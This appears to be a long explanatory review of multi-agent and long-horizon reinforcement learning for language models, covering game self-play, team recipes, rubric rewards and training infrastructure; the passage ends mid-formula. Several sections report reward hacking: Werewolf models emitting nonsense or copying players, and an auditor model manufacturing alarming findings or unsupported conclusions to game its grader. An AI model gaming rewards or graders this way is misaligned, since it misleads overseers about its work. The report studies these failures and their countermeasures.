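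These games resemble the ones in training, so it is more surprising that skill also seemed to transfer from a competitive game to a cooperative one. The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist averaged 2.0 points at Mini Hanabi, compared with 1.2 for the untrained model and 2.2 for the specialist trained on that game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Tic-Tac-Toe teaches general skills such as planning over turns. Some of the gain may simply come from answering briefly and in the right format, which avoids needless losses.

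Another experiment in the paper makes this result harder to trust. A model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker together, without Mini Hanabi, scored 24 on Mini Hanabi, while the untrained model scored 30. Models trained on only Tic-Tac-Toe or only Kuhn Poker scored 50 and 45. The paper attributes the low score to the lack of cooperative practice, but the single-game models had no cooperative practice either. Since each game raised the score on its own, training on both should not have lowered it. Chance variation between training runs could explain the discrepancy, but the published tables give one value per condition and no measure of that variation.

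The evidence that a changing partner helps is stronger. A poker specialist trained against a fixed opponent that played Kuhn Poker perfectly did slightly worse at Kuhn Poker than the self-play version and scored zero on all five other games. A Tic-Tac-Toe specialist trained against a fixed search program became better at Tic-Tac-Toe but worse at both versions of Hanabi. As in XLand, variety in the other players seems to help prevent agents from learning habits that work in only one setting.

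### From games to debate and teamwork

The models had practised together only in games. The researchers then put them, with no further training, into two team systems designed by others. In Multi-Agent Debate (MAD), one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it and a judge decides. In AutoGen, agents cooperate through conversation. In this study, an AutoGen assistant proposed solutions and a second agent stood in for the user.

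The tests were seven sets of mathematics and science questions, including AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each entry below gives the untrained model's percentage of correct answers, followed by the generalist's.

| Setting | Average of seven tests | AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7 → 62.8 | 36.7 → 33.3 | 39.4 → 34.9 |
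| Debate (MAD) | 72.5 → 76.0 | 40.0 → 46.7 | 37.9 → 45.5 |
| Cooperation (AutoGen) | 79.1 → 82.2 | 56.7 → 66.7 | 47.5 → 50.0 |

The largest gains were 10.0 percentage points on AIME with the cooperative system and 7.6 on GPQA-Diamond with debate. The best average gain was 3.5 points, also with debate. The AIME set has 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is three more correct answers. The GPQA-Diamond gain is 15 more correct answers out of 198, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples.

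All these gains are relative to an untrained model, which is a weak baseline. A stronger one is SPIRAL, an earlier method that trains a model through self-play on competitive games only. It averaged 73.4% in debate and 80.1% in AutoGen, 2.6 and 2.1 points below the generalist. When the researchers used SPIRAL's way of calculating advantages with their own three games, the averages were 74.2% and 80.4%. Most of the generalist's lead therefore seems to come from the changes to GRPO rather than from the choice of games.

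The single-agent results are the best evidence that training made the model a better teammate rather than only a better reasoner. After training, the generalist answered fewer GPQA-Diamond questions correctly when it worked alone but more when it debated, and the same happened on AIME. Better individual reasoning doesn't easily explain that pattern.

However, the comparison is flawed because Yuan and colleagues used different testing software for single agents and for teams. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, the untrained model scored 39.8% alone and 80.7% in debate, a gap far too large to credit to the debate. Differences in how the software presents questions and extracts answers could account for much of it. These differences could also hide or exaggerate a change in the model's own ability.

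The researchers also looked for teamwork in the transcripts. They sorted the failures in the GPQA-Diamond debates into types and found that failures between agents, such as ignoring the other side's argument or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5 percentage points. Formatting errors, loops and similar problems fell by about seven points. In one AutoGen conversation, the agent noticed that its partner had left out the agreed closing word, and reasoned that the partner might be unsure of its answer. The agent had learned to read hints in a similar way in Hanabi. The skill could plausibly transfer this way, but a single example can't show how often it did.

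The evidence is mixed on whether cooperative practice in particular helps models cooperate. Leaving Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game, out of training lowered the average by 1.8 points in AutoGen and by 0.7 in debate, which is consistent with a benefit. But the poker specialist, trained only on competitive play, tied with the Mini Hanabi specialist in AutoGen at 81.5%.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the training with a model of eight billion parameters. The average gains were similar, at 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen. AIME scores rose by 10 points in both, but the debating team gained only half a point on GPQA-Diamond. An average gain of about three points therefore looks more reliable than the 7.6-point gain on one test.

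The study doesn't compare the teams with one agent that has the same number of tokens, or game training with the same amount of individual training on mathematics. A developer therefore couldn't tell from these results whether to use computing power for games, for ordinary problems or for letting one agent think for longer.

### Conversations, social situations and equal budgets

Games have rules that determine who won. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead used conversations in which one model speaks for every participant. All the participants write at the same time each turn, and everyone sees what the others wrote before the next turn. They dropped GRPO's comparison within a group because participants in one conversation affect each other's results, so those results don't come from separate attempts at the same task. They used PPO instead, first estimating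 the advantage of each turn and then dividing it among the words in that turn.

In the first setting, two characters have private goals that often conflict. One might want to sell apples for $2.00 a pound while the other wants to pay $1.50. At the end, GPT-5 scored each participant on reaching its goal, maintaining the relationship and several other criteria. The trained seven-billion-parameter model then had 100 conversations with its untrained version. It scored moderately higher on the criteria used in training and showed larger gains on new ones, such as seeking a compromise. Another version of GPT-5 judged this final test, so the model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 models rate highly.

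The second setting was Werewolf, a game for six or nine players in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and the losers 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when they used the trained model. Werewolves that survived to the end had supported each other's claims in 41% of interactions, compared with 32% for those voted out earlier. Both figures describe the trained model, so they link cooperation to survival but don't show that training increased cooperation.

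This project also ran into reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task properly. One side always wins at Werewolf, so even if every player writes nonsense, roughly half of it still earns a reward. The models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages and copied other players. In response, Jiang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate games played by human experts. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether every statement was natural, showed some reasoning and had the right format, and a statement that failed earned no reward for that turn. The researchers also stopped training when too many statements failed or the model's output became increasingly random. Without these measures, training collapsed easily.

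Multi-Agent Reward Optimization (MARO) trains models in simulated social situations, where they interact, negotiate and compete. It splits the final success or failure into a value for each action, and adjusts the weight of training examples so that common roles don't dominate. The gains extended to mathematics and following instructions. This transfer is broader than transfer from one game to another, but it is stronger evidence of improved reasoning than of improved teamwork, since a model can solve those problems alone.

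MARTI, an open-source framework from Tsinghua University, addresses one of the gaps in MARSHAL. It both runs and trains teams of models, whereas systems such as AutoGen only run them and the usual reinforcement-learning libraries train one model at a time. On mathematics problems, its trained teams outperformed single agents with the same inference budget once training had converged. Developers need this comparison when deciding how to use a model, but it doesn't account for the compute used in training.

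### A recipe that costs about $50

In November 2026, the AI company Hugging Face published instructions that let outsiders train a cooperating team. In *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, Ben Burtenshaw and Kashif Rasul (2026) put the cost of their example at roughly $50, for about five hours on two H200s (Nvidia data-centre processors). Burtenshaw has also given a figure of about $20, according to a Chinese news report on the project, 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究：20美元，让多智能体协同任务成功率大涨11倍* (2026).

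The recipe reproduces Jha and colleagues' private-number task, in which one team member must submit everyone's numbers in order. The numbers run from 1 to 99, and each team has four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

In the original version, an agent has one tool for sending a message to one teammate or all of them, and another for reading the messages it has received. It can't see its teammates' reasoning. When a message arrives, the software notifies the agent, which can then read it or keep working. Agents don't take fixed turns, so a slow agent doesn't hold up the others. The agents' names change between episodes because the team could otherwise learn a convention such as "agent 1 always collects the numbers", which would fail with different names.

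Every member again receives the team's score, minus a penalty for token use. In Jha and colleagues' formula, a successful team that uses half its token allowance receives 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. They reward the team's best answer rather than the average of its members' answers. An average would give each agent a reason to solve the problem separately and then argue for its own result.

Agents get no separate reward for sending messages, so they communicate only if it helps the team succeed. Jha and colleagues' prompt explains what the team must do and includes examples of how to send and read messages, so the agents don't have to invent the procedure. They do have to learn to follow it reliably when messages arrive in an unpredictable order. Each agent must send its number, keep track of who sent which value, count a repeated message only once, and wait for three different teammates before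 submitting. This is difficult for such a small model, and early in training, teams succeeded in only 6.6% of attempts.

oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the recipe, reports that the teams succeeded 82.3% of the time after 75 updates. Tokens per team fell by 37%, from about 13,000 to 8,000. Fewer unnecessary messages would explain part of this fall, but the penalty covers everything an agent writes, so shorter reasoning could explain it too.

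Both success rates come from problems the teams saw during training. The trained team also solved 26 of 32 held-out test problems (81%), so it is unlikely that the agents had just memorised answers. Because the test set was so small, the standard error is about seven percentage points. A separate run using TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, reached 60.9% on test problems after 50 updates. That run used different software and stopped earlier, so the gap between the two test results doesn't show how much results vary when the same training is repeated.

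An untrained team given eight attempts at each problem solved 37.5% of them, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. This is close to the 42% expected from eight independent attempts that each succeed 6.6% of the time. The trained team succeeded more than twice as often with one attempt and a thirteenth of the tokens. For this task, learning to communicate helped more than extra attempts did, at least before counting the compute used for training.

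That control shows that the team improved, but not that a team is better than one agent. The task is designed to require communication, since an agent that knew only its own number would have to guess the other three. A single agent that knew all four would only have to sort them. 智东西 reports that the next part of the series will use problems one agent can solve alone, and will compare teams with individuals on equal budgets.

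So far, the broader controls come from Jha and colleagues' own experiments. Besides the individual rewards that led agents to withhold their numbers, they tested a version that learned by imitating its own successful team attempts, but it failed to learn reliable coordination. They also report that when teams trained with four agents were expanded to eight, they solved more than 25 times as many coordination problems as the strongest baseline. Since no team can solve more than 100% of the problems, that baseline must have solved fewer than 4%. The ratio therefore reflects how poorly the other methods worked in larger teams as much as how well the trained agents did.

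### Small models, short episodes and clear answers

Training a small model to cooperate may partly repair weaknesses that larger models don't have. Jiang and colleagues found that their models often lost track of long conversations or repeated what others had said. A leading model of late 2026 could probably exchange four numbers without this training. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can teach cooperation to a model that lacks it, but not how much it would help a model that already communicates well.

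Agents in larger teams would also need to communicate differently. If every agent sends one message to all the others, a team of n agents handles n(n − 1) deliveries. That is 12 for four agents, 240 for 16 and almost 100 million for 10,000. An agent that waits to hear from everyone, as the private-number task requires, would be useless in a team of 10,000. Agents would have to learn whom to ignore, and they have little reason to learn this in teams of two or four. Yuan and colleagues expect games with more players to make both credit assignment and learning alongside changing partners considerably harder.

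The short episodes are harder to replace. The MARSHAL generalist learned from 384 records of play per update, each covering one player's part in a game, for a total of 76,800. If each record instead covered an agent's 48 hours on the image-classifier task, producing that many would take 420 agent-years. The researchers also planned for about 16 turns per game so that the whole history would fit into the model's memory. None of these agents had to recover from a bad decision made a day earlier or work out from notes what a teammate had been trying to do.

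Yuan and colleagues name collaborative research as a possible next environment for this kind of training, but its results would be much harder to score than a sorted list or a finished game of Hanabi, which a program can check with certainty. The negotiations in *One Model, All Roles* had no such test, so another language model judged how well each participant had done.

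## Training on long tasks that no unit test can grade

Most of the work developers want agents to do can't be checked automatically. A legal memo can cite the right documents and still recommend the wrong thing, and a research plan can look sensible for a day before it fails. In 2026, several developers trained models on this kind of work. The main systems below each trained one agent, so they provide no direct evidence about teamwork, but training a team of research agents would require the same kinds of tasks, graders and software.

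### Why code came first

Tests that programmers write for their own use also make good rewards. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the environment runs the model's code in a sandbox (an isolated computer) and bases the reward on the share of tests the code passes. Rerunning the tests takes almost no compute, and any program that works can pass, even one nobody expected. Mathematics problems with known answers have similar advantages. But 机器之心 explains in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026) that quality in open-ended tasks, such as writing and research analysis, depends on completeness, logic, relevance and originality together, which no simple rule can calculate.

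In *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) divides an environment into a harness, tasks and rewards. The harness is the software through which the model acts. In his example, the harness lets a model search Wikipedia, and training on those searches raised Qwen3-4B's score from about 55% to 89%.

Outside code, developers have to build all three parts for a large number of tasks. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning for agents now uses about a million environments, and that large runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. A hundred experts who each wrote one task a day would need about 27 years to write a million.

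The harness can also be a bottleneck. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) replaced the live web with a local collection of pages to train agents on research questions that need hundreds of searches. The time an agent spent waiting for searches in each episode fell from 186 seconds to 0.8, and the search bill fell from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained on the local collection then scored 38.2% on the live web, compared with 35.4% for agents trained on the live web and 27.5% before training. The substitution works because the answers already exist, so it can't replace an experiment that nobody has run.

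Rewards are the hardest part of training on these tasks. In forecasting, they can be based on what happens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it doesn't. An agent can't raise this score through flattery, but the score is noisy, because even when 70% is the true probability, the forecast gets the lower score three times in ten.

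Another approach hides a checkable fact inside an open-ended task. In SpyRL, which 机器之心 also describes, several players summarise a report, but one of them, the spy, receives a copy with key passages blanked out. The players read all the summaries and vote on who the spy is. Software can check the votes because it chose the spy, and players whose summaries attract suspicion lose reward. No judge grades the writing, but in blind tests on two sets of creative-writing prompts, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's work to the untrained model's 80% of the time on one set and 85% on the other. The players compete, so the game doesn't train teamwork, and a gap in a summary is easier to spot than a flaw in a research strategy.

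### A rubric for every task

A rubric, or list of written criteria, can cover a much wider range of work. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested the idea in medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each question. In October 2026, Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* extended it to long tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. The company trained GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, to produce documents such as investment memos and lawsuit chronologies.

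Paper Instruments first considered building tasks from records of real users at work. These tasks are realistic, but users leave their assumptions unstated. A user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a reward built from that conversation would penalise an agent that ranked them by market value. The trainers would also have to restore every file and system exactly as it was. Experts can write clearer tasks, but this is slow and expensive. The company therefore generated all its tasks with software, using a separate process for each field, and filtered them for quality and difficulty.

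The process creates the task and its rubric together. Each criterion covers one point that an answer either meets or doesn't, so an agent that meets only some of the criteria still earns credit for those. Each criterion also includes the facts, dates and thresholds a judge needs to check it.

The company's published example is a board update about a financial forecast, now in version 7 (v7). The board can already adopt v7 as the only forecast for valuation work and approve the general message for the roadshow, a series of presentations to investors. Lawyers must still clear the exact public wording and the tables of projections. Criterion 13 checks whether the answer separates what the board can approve now from what the lawyers must still clear. Paper Instruments compares this criterion with two badly written ones, one that requires a particular phrase and order, and one that requires only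 "a useful forecast update for the board".

| Answer | What it tells the board | Exact phrase and order | "Useful update" | Criterion 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | What to approve now, then what lawyers must clear | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | The same points in different words | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C | The same points, with the lawyers first | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| D | Only what to approve | Fail | Pass | Fail |
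| E | Only what lawyers must clear | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| F | Only the price multiples that v7 implies | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The reward is a weighted average of the marks for the criteria, with weights that should reflect how much each criterion matters to a professional. Suppose the weights add up to 40 and criterion 13 is worth 4. Four attempts each earn 26 points on the other criteria, and two of them also meet criterion 13. Those two score 0.75 and the others 0.65. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO's formula gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

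In this example the entire training signal comes from one criterion, so if the judge misreads it, the update pushes the model the wrong way at full strength. This could happen because criterion 13 describes v7 as the "sole" basis for forecasts, while answer C says only that the board can approve v7, so a strict judge could reasonably fail the answer.

### What a gain of 4.1 points can show

Ultramarine beat its base model on all six benchmarks that the company used. The product page for Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* gives the scores:

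| Benchmark | Base model | Ultramarine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI Knowledge Work (the company's own) | 52.0 | 59.3 | 7.3 |
| JobBench | 56.3 | 62.9 | 6.6 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 4.2 |
| FrontierFinance | 50.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| DiligenceBench | 48.2 | 50.6 | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 48.8 | 50.2 | 1.4 |

The average gain is 4.1 points, or 3.4 without the company's own benchmark. The largest gain came on that benchmark, which was made by the same people who designed the training tasks, so both may favour the same style of answer. A shared style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the gain on JobBench, an outside test, was nearly as large.

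The smaller gains are harder to interpret. On the company's own benchmark, Claude Fable 5's score fell from 50.8 with low reasoning effort to 48.6 with medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 53.4 with medium to 50.5 with high. The extra reasoning may have hurt these models, but chance could also explain drops of two or three points. If the other benchmarks are as noisy, three of the six gains could be mostly noise. Some of the base model's scores also come from public sources, not the company's own runs, so the base and trained models may not have worked under the same conditions.

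Paper Instruments points out that scores on its benchmark correlate at 0.81 with a general index of model ability. This suggests the benchmark measures something real but doesn't show that lawyers or bankers would prefer Ultramarine's work. The cost comparison is more useful to a buyer. On this benchmark, Ultramarine scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at maximum effort, for $0.13 per task instead of $8.19.

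### Rewarding an agent for the model it trains

Some research tasks supply their own score, because the result is something that people can test. In ai-trains-ai, a project released in July 2026, one agent designs the training of a smaller model and earns a reward for how well that model performs. *AI Trains AI* (2026), an analysis of the project, names its creator as the software engineer Dan Austin. An episode has five steps:

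1. The agent, based on Qwen3.6, receives a task, such as teaching a small model to answer queries that take several steps.
2. It writes a complete training plan, including the data, the tools, the reward rules and the settings. It also chooses whether to start from a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.
3. Software checks that the plan can run.
4. A graphics processor carries out the plan once.
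5. A hidden test scores the small model, and that score becomes part of the agent's reward.

The formula is:

reward = 0.35 × validation efficiency + 0.60 × job quality + 0.05 × training speed

Validation efficiency measures how readily the agent produces a plan that runs. Job quality combines the small model's final score with its improvement over the better of the two untrained models.

Each episode requires one real training run. Austin's own description of the trained agent, *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)* (Danau5tin), reports about 1,750 of these runs, or about 32 for each of the project's 54 updates. It gives no price per run, but if each used one processor for an hour at $3, the whole set would cost about $5,000, before the cost of running the agent itself. Hide-and-seek, by comparison, completed 1,750 episodes in less than two seconds.

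The reward rose from around zero to a peak of 0.63. At first the agent mainly learned to submit valid plans, and the small models hardly improved. Later, job quality rose from about 0.30 to 0.41. Job quality had a weight of 0.60 in the reward, so this increase added only about 0.07, whereas learning to submit valid plans could add up to 0.35. Someone who looked only at the reward curve would therefore overestimate how much the agent had learned about training models.

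The agent also started from the larger model more often, in 95% of jobs, up from 42%, and set its own training parameters in about 78%, up from 21%. Choosing the larger model was sensible but not very difficult, since a tool showed the agent how both models scored before training. No experiment separated the effect of this choice from that of the other settings.

Austin also left one type of task, sorting incidents by urgency, out of training to test for transfer. The average score on it was 0.399 before training, 0.438 at the next check, 0.545 after 34 updates and 0.492 after 54. Each average comes from only ten attempts, and Austin released the version from update 34 because it scored highest, so 0.545 is probably an overestimate. The results suggest some transfer to a related task, but they are too noisy to show how much.

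The project also leaves out a large part of research. The agent submits its plan before it sees any results and can't revise it, so it practices designing one experiment but not deciding what to do when an experiment fails.

### Software for episodes that last days

An agent that revises its plans needs long episodes, which are awkward for the training software. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (4 December 2026) describes reinforcement learning with a model of three trillion parameters, a context (the text the model can take into account at once) of one million tokens, and a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, which are processors built for AI. The company used the system to train MiniMax M4, which MiniMax (2026) lists at 2.74 trillion parameters.

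One difficulty is that the model changes while an episode is running. Suppose version 100 of a model starts a 48-hour episode, and the trainer updates the model every 45 minutes with results from other episodes. By the time the episode ends, the current model is version 164, and the episode is stale because it records decisions that version 164 might not make.

The alternative is to start no new episodes before each update and let the ones in progress finish, as Alibaba's training system AgentJet does. This works for short tasks, but with 48-hour episodes, the 200 updates that MARSHAL's models received would take at least 400 days.

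*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on episodes up to 64 updates old. The software records the probability of each token when the model writes it. At training time, it divides the current model's probability for that token by the recorded one and uses the result as the token's weight. If the old model gave a token probability 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.1, the token gets a weight of 0.5.

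The method fails if the software for running the model and the software for training it calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, because the correction then responds to calculation errors as well as to real changes in the model. After this mismatch was fixed, one training run stayed stable for 20,000 updates, and training ran 2.4 times as fast as when it waited for each batch. But the correction applies to one token at a time. A decision by an older version of the model may have led the project into a state the current model would never reach, and reweighting the later tokens doesn't change that.

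The order in which episodes finish can also distort training. If the trainer takes episodes as they finish, the first batches consist mostly of short, easy tasks. If it takes them in their original order, one slow episode holds up all the others. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a compromise called windowed-FIFO ("first in, first out") scheduling, in which the trainer can take any finished episode from a window at the front of the queue, but none from further back.

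Long episodes also contain a lot of repetition. Each time an agent calls the model, it sends its history so far, so the twentieth call includes nearly everything in the nineteenth. If an agent makes 20 calls and adds 1,000 tokens each time, the trainer has to process 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, although the full history has only 20,000. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJet*, remove this repetition by merging overlapping histories:

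1. The software starts with the last call and compares it with each earlier one.
2. If an earlier call matches the beginning of the later one, the software folds it into the later call.
3. It keeps a record of which tokens the model wrote and which came from the environment.
4. The trainer then processes the merged history once and learns only from the model's own tokens.

On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, merging made the update step 6.25 times faster on average. In the 20-call example, merging cuts the number of tokens by a factor of 10.5, and the reduction grows with the number of calls. The reduction would be smaller for a team, because agents with separate conversations have separate histories. If four agents made five calls each, merging would cut the tokens from 60,000 to 20,000, a factor of three.

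A faster update also doesn't help much when the episodes are slow. If collecting them takes 48 hours and merging cuts the update from 60 minutes to about ten, the whole cycle gets less than 2% shorter. Merging can also reduce accuracy. Some models drop their earlier reasoning from the history, so two calls can look the same as text but consist of different tokens. Merging them saves time but trains the model on a history that differs slightly from the one it saw. Fu and colleagues call their default setting conservative where they report the 6.25-fold gain, but elsewhere they list the looser text match as the default, so it's unclear how much the speed-up reduces accuracy.

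Even a very large context eventually fills up. MiniMax's *Forge* gives a context length of 200,000 tokens for the first version of the system. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step would fill that in 40 steps, and a million tokens in 200. It then has to delete or summarise part of its history. According to Fu and colleagues, Forge treats this as one of the agent's actions during training, so the final reward also affects what the agent learns to keep. However, summaries make merging less effective because the next call no longer begins with the old history.

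The last difficulty is that the reward arrives late. A trainer that compares eight attempts at one task must wait for the slowest. AgentJet lets developers start an update after a set number of episodes, after all attempts at a set number of tasks have finished, or only after enough tasks have attempts with different scores. The third option takes longer, but it avoids updating on groups with identical scores, which give GRPO no training signal. Rubrics make such groups less common, because attempts that all fail overall can still differ on individual criteria. However, rubrics don't help identify which of several hundred steps caused the failure.

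### How graders fail and how agents game them

A faulty score can mislead training even if the agent does nothing deceptive. In an early run of ai-trains-ai, a program was supposed to check whether the small model had used its tools, but it looked for the tool's name in the wrong place. This check had a weight of 0.4 and never detected a tool call, yet the reward still rose. Austin's tests had missed the fault because their data was structured differently from the real data. He discarded the trained agents, redesigned the tasks and scoring, and started again. The results described earlier come from the new run.

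Agents can also learn to exploit a grader that works as intended. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. Like research, this involves collecting evidence and drawing a conclusion. They tried one reward for how concerning the findings looked and another for targets with a planted hidden behaviour. The auditor gamed both, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

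Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and this method was more robust. They also mixed in targets with nothing to find, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. With these changes, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its investigations also became more realistic, although the training did not directly reward realism.

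Keeping the rubric secret offers limited protection. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to infer a hidden judge's preferences from its scores alone, and leading models did better as they received more scores. A model in training receives thousands of scores, so it has many chances to learn the judge's preferences along with the task.

Paper Instruments writes criteria that include specific facts, so that a plausible but wrong answer is less likely to pass. An agent could still try to mention everything a judge might look for, but Ultramarine wrote 6.5% fewer tokens than its base model across the six benchmarks, which is evidence against simple padding. MiniMax ties rewards to the finished work product, which should make it harder for an agent to earn credit by describing work it never did. Brown suggests recording measures such as the number of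 tool calls but giving them zero weight in the reward, so that developers can watch for strange behaviour without giving the agent a reason to hide it.

A grader can also become too weak as the agent improves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that improves agents and their evaluators together. The evaluator stays fixed during each phase so that scores remain comparable. At a checkpoint, the system can replace the evaluator only if a new one does better on examples with trusted answers, and it then deletes the old scores. The method improved results on writing and reviewing scientific papers and on competition-level proofs. It is harder to apply to open-ended research, where trusted examples are scarce because nobody has reliable answers to questions at the edge of knowledge.

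### Did the agents become better planners?

An agent could score higher on a long task because it plans better, knows more, keeps going for longer or makes fewer mistakes at each step.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that the company's own researchers gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is a large gain on real work, but better models, better tools, more computing power or a different choice of tasks could all have contributed. The choice of tasks matters because success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. If monitoring grew from a quarter to half of a workload made up of these two tasks, the average success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% without any change in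 the agents.

Greater reliability on short tasks can also look like better planning on long ones. Suppose a project depends on completing three short tasks in a row, each with the same chance of success. If that chance doubles from 23% to 46%, the project's success rate rises eightfold, from 1.2% to 9.7%, even though the plan is the same. A higher success rate on assigned tasks is also weak evidence that agents can choose the tasks themselves. Owen (2026) answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

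Feynman-0 Flash, another model trained from GLM-5.3 Flash, provides some evidence about knowledge. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) reports training it only on physics research tasks written by physicists, and testing it on a wider range of work:

| Benchmark | Base model | After training | Source of the base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics, whole research projects | 1.5% | 7.1% | Another evaluator |
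| Terminal-Bench-Science, tasks across the sciences | 4.8% | 10.0% | Another evaluator, with a shorter time limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, general computer work | 35.8% | 37.9% | Public leaderboard |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 51.6% | 56.1% | Another evaluator |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 89.5% | 89.8% | BenchFlow, in the same set-up |

The score on science questions barely changed, so new factual knowledge probably doesn't explain the gains on longer tasks, although scores near 90% leave little room to improve. The gains also extended beyond physics, since five of the six Terminal-Bench-Science tasks that only the trained model solved in BenchFlow's own runs came from other sciences. But the published comparison gave the trained model 24 hours per task and the base model eight, so working longer could account for much of the difference. The FrontierPhysics result is also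 based on only four solved tasks out of 56.

Ultramarine's results suggest that persistence does not explain its gains, since it wrote less overall. But on the company's own benchmark, where it gained most, it cost $0.13 per task compared with $0.10 for the base model. The price per token was the same, so it must have read or written more there, or reused less stored text. It may also have learned what a good memo contains, which would be useful knowledge but not better planning.

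Girit and colleagues found that leading models left part of their budget unused by default, and that Claude Fable 5 stopped improving when it had the largest number of scores to learn from. Training could improve results just by getting models to use their whole budget. Better tools can also help agents follow a better plan, because part of the plan can be built into the software. *AutoTrainess* gives agents tools that guide them through planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, and these work better than an ordinary command line.

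The ai-trains-ai project comes closest to isolating planning. The agent writes the plan and fixed software carries it out, so persistence during training can't improve the result. The agent's plans improved, at least partly because it learned to choose the larger model.

In a clearer experiment, the trained and untrained versions of a model would each write plans, and each version would then carry out both sets with the same number of tokens. If the untrained version did better with the trained version's plans than with its own, training would have improved planning. Moonshot came closer to this design when it trained an orchestrator to split work among subagents that stayed fixed.

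## Moonshot's Kimi K2.5: an orchestrator trained to split work

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The model can work alone or run a team of agents, which the company calls an Agent Swarm. In one example from *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, K2.5 had to find the top three YouTube channels in each of 100 fields. It created 100 subagents, gave each one a field to search, and put their findings into a spreadsheet. This job has an obvious split into 100 parts. When the parts are less obvious, it is harder to decide whether to split a job, how to divide it, and how many agents to use. Moonshot tried to teach the model to make these decisions with reinforcement learning.

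*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). The orchestrator can search, browse and run code like an ordinary agent. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and another that assigns the subagent a task. Each subagent works in its own context and sends back one message when it finishes. None of the listed tools lets subagents message each other, so the orchestrator has to relay anything one needs from another.

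According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 steps. Zhang treats these as company figures that outsiders haven't reproduced. A swarm that reached both limits would average 15 steps per subagent, so K2.5 is better evidence about splitting broad jobs into short ones than about projects that last for days.

Moonshot generated training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits on steps and tool calls. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning before combining them. There were also tasks that involved analysing long documents or downloading large sets of files. Moonshot never instructed the model to split the work, so it had to learn on its own that splitting helped.

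### Why the subagents stayed frozen

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, which practised running a team of subagents. The subagents were earlier saved versions of the model. Moonshot kept their weights fixed and left their output out of the training updates. To save computing power, it began with small subagents and later switched to larger ones. The Kimi Team describe no stage in which the orchestrator and subagents learned together.

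Freezing the subagents avoids the instability of training all the agents at once and simplifies credit assignment. Suppose the orchestrator takes 4 steps and three subagents take 10, 14 and 30. If they all learned from a shared reward, all 58 steps would get credit for a correct answer, even those of a subagent that reported a wrong date the orchestrator ignored. With frozen subagents, only the orchestrator's 4 steps get credit or blame. The subagents' messages count as information from the environment, like search results.

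The score is still noisy. The orchestrator can divide the work sensibly and still score poorly because one subagent had an unlucky search. Moonshot reduces this problem by comparing several attempts at each task, as GRPO does. Its training software can manage up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, including those of subagents, but these are spread across many separate episodes rather than belonging to one team.

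The disadvantage is that the orchestrator learns to manage only one kind of worker. For example, it may learn to keep assignments short because its subagents lose track of long ones. In the tests, the subagents also ran on K2.5, but PARL had never rewarded the model for being a useful subagent. Training every member on a shared reward removes this limit but brings back the problem of dividing credit.

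### A bonus for teamwork that fades away

The PARL reward adds two bonuses to the score for the task:

reward = task performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

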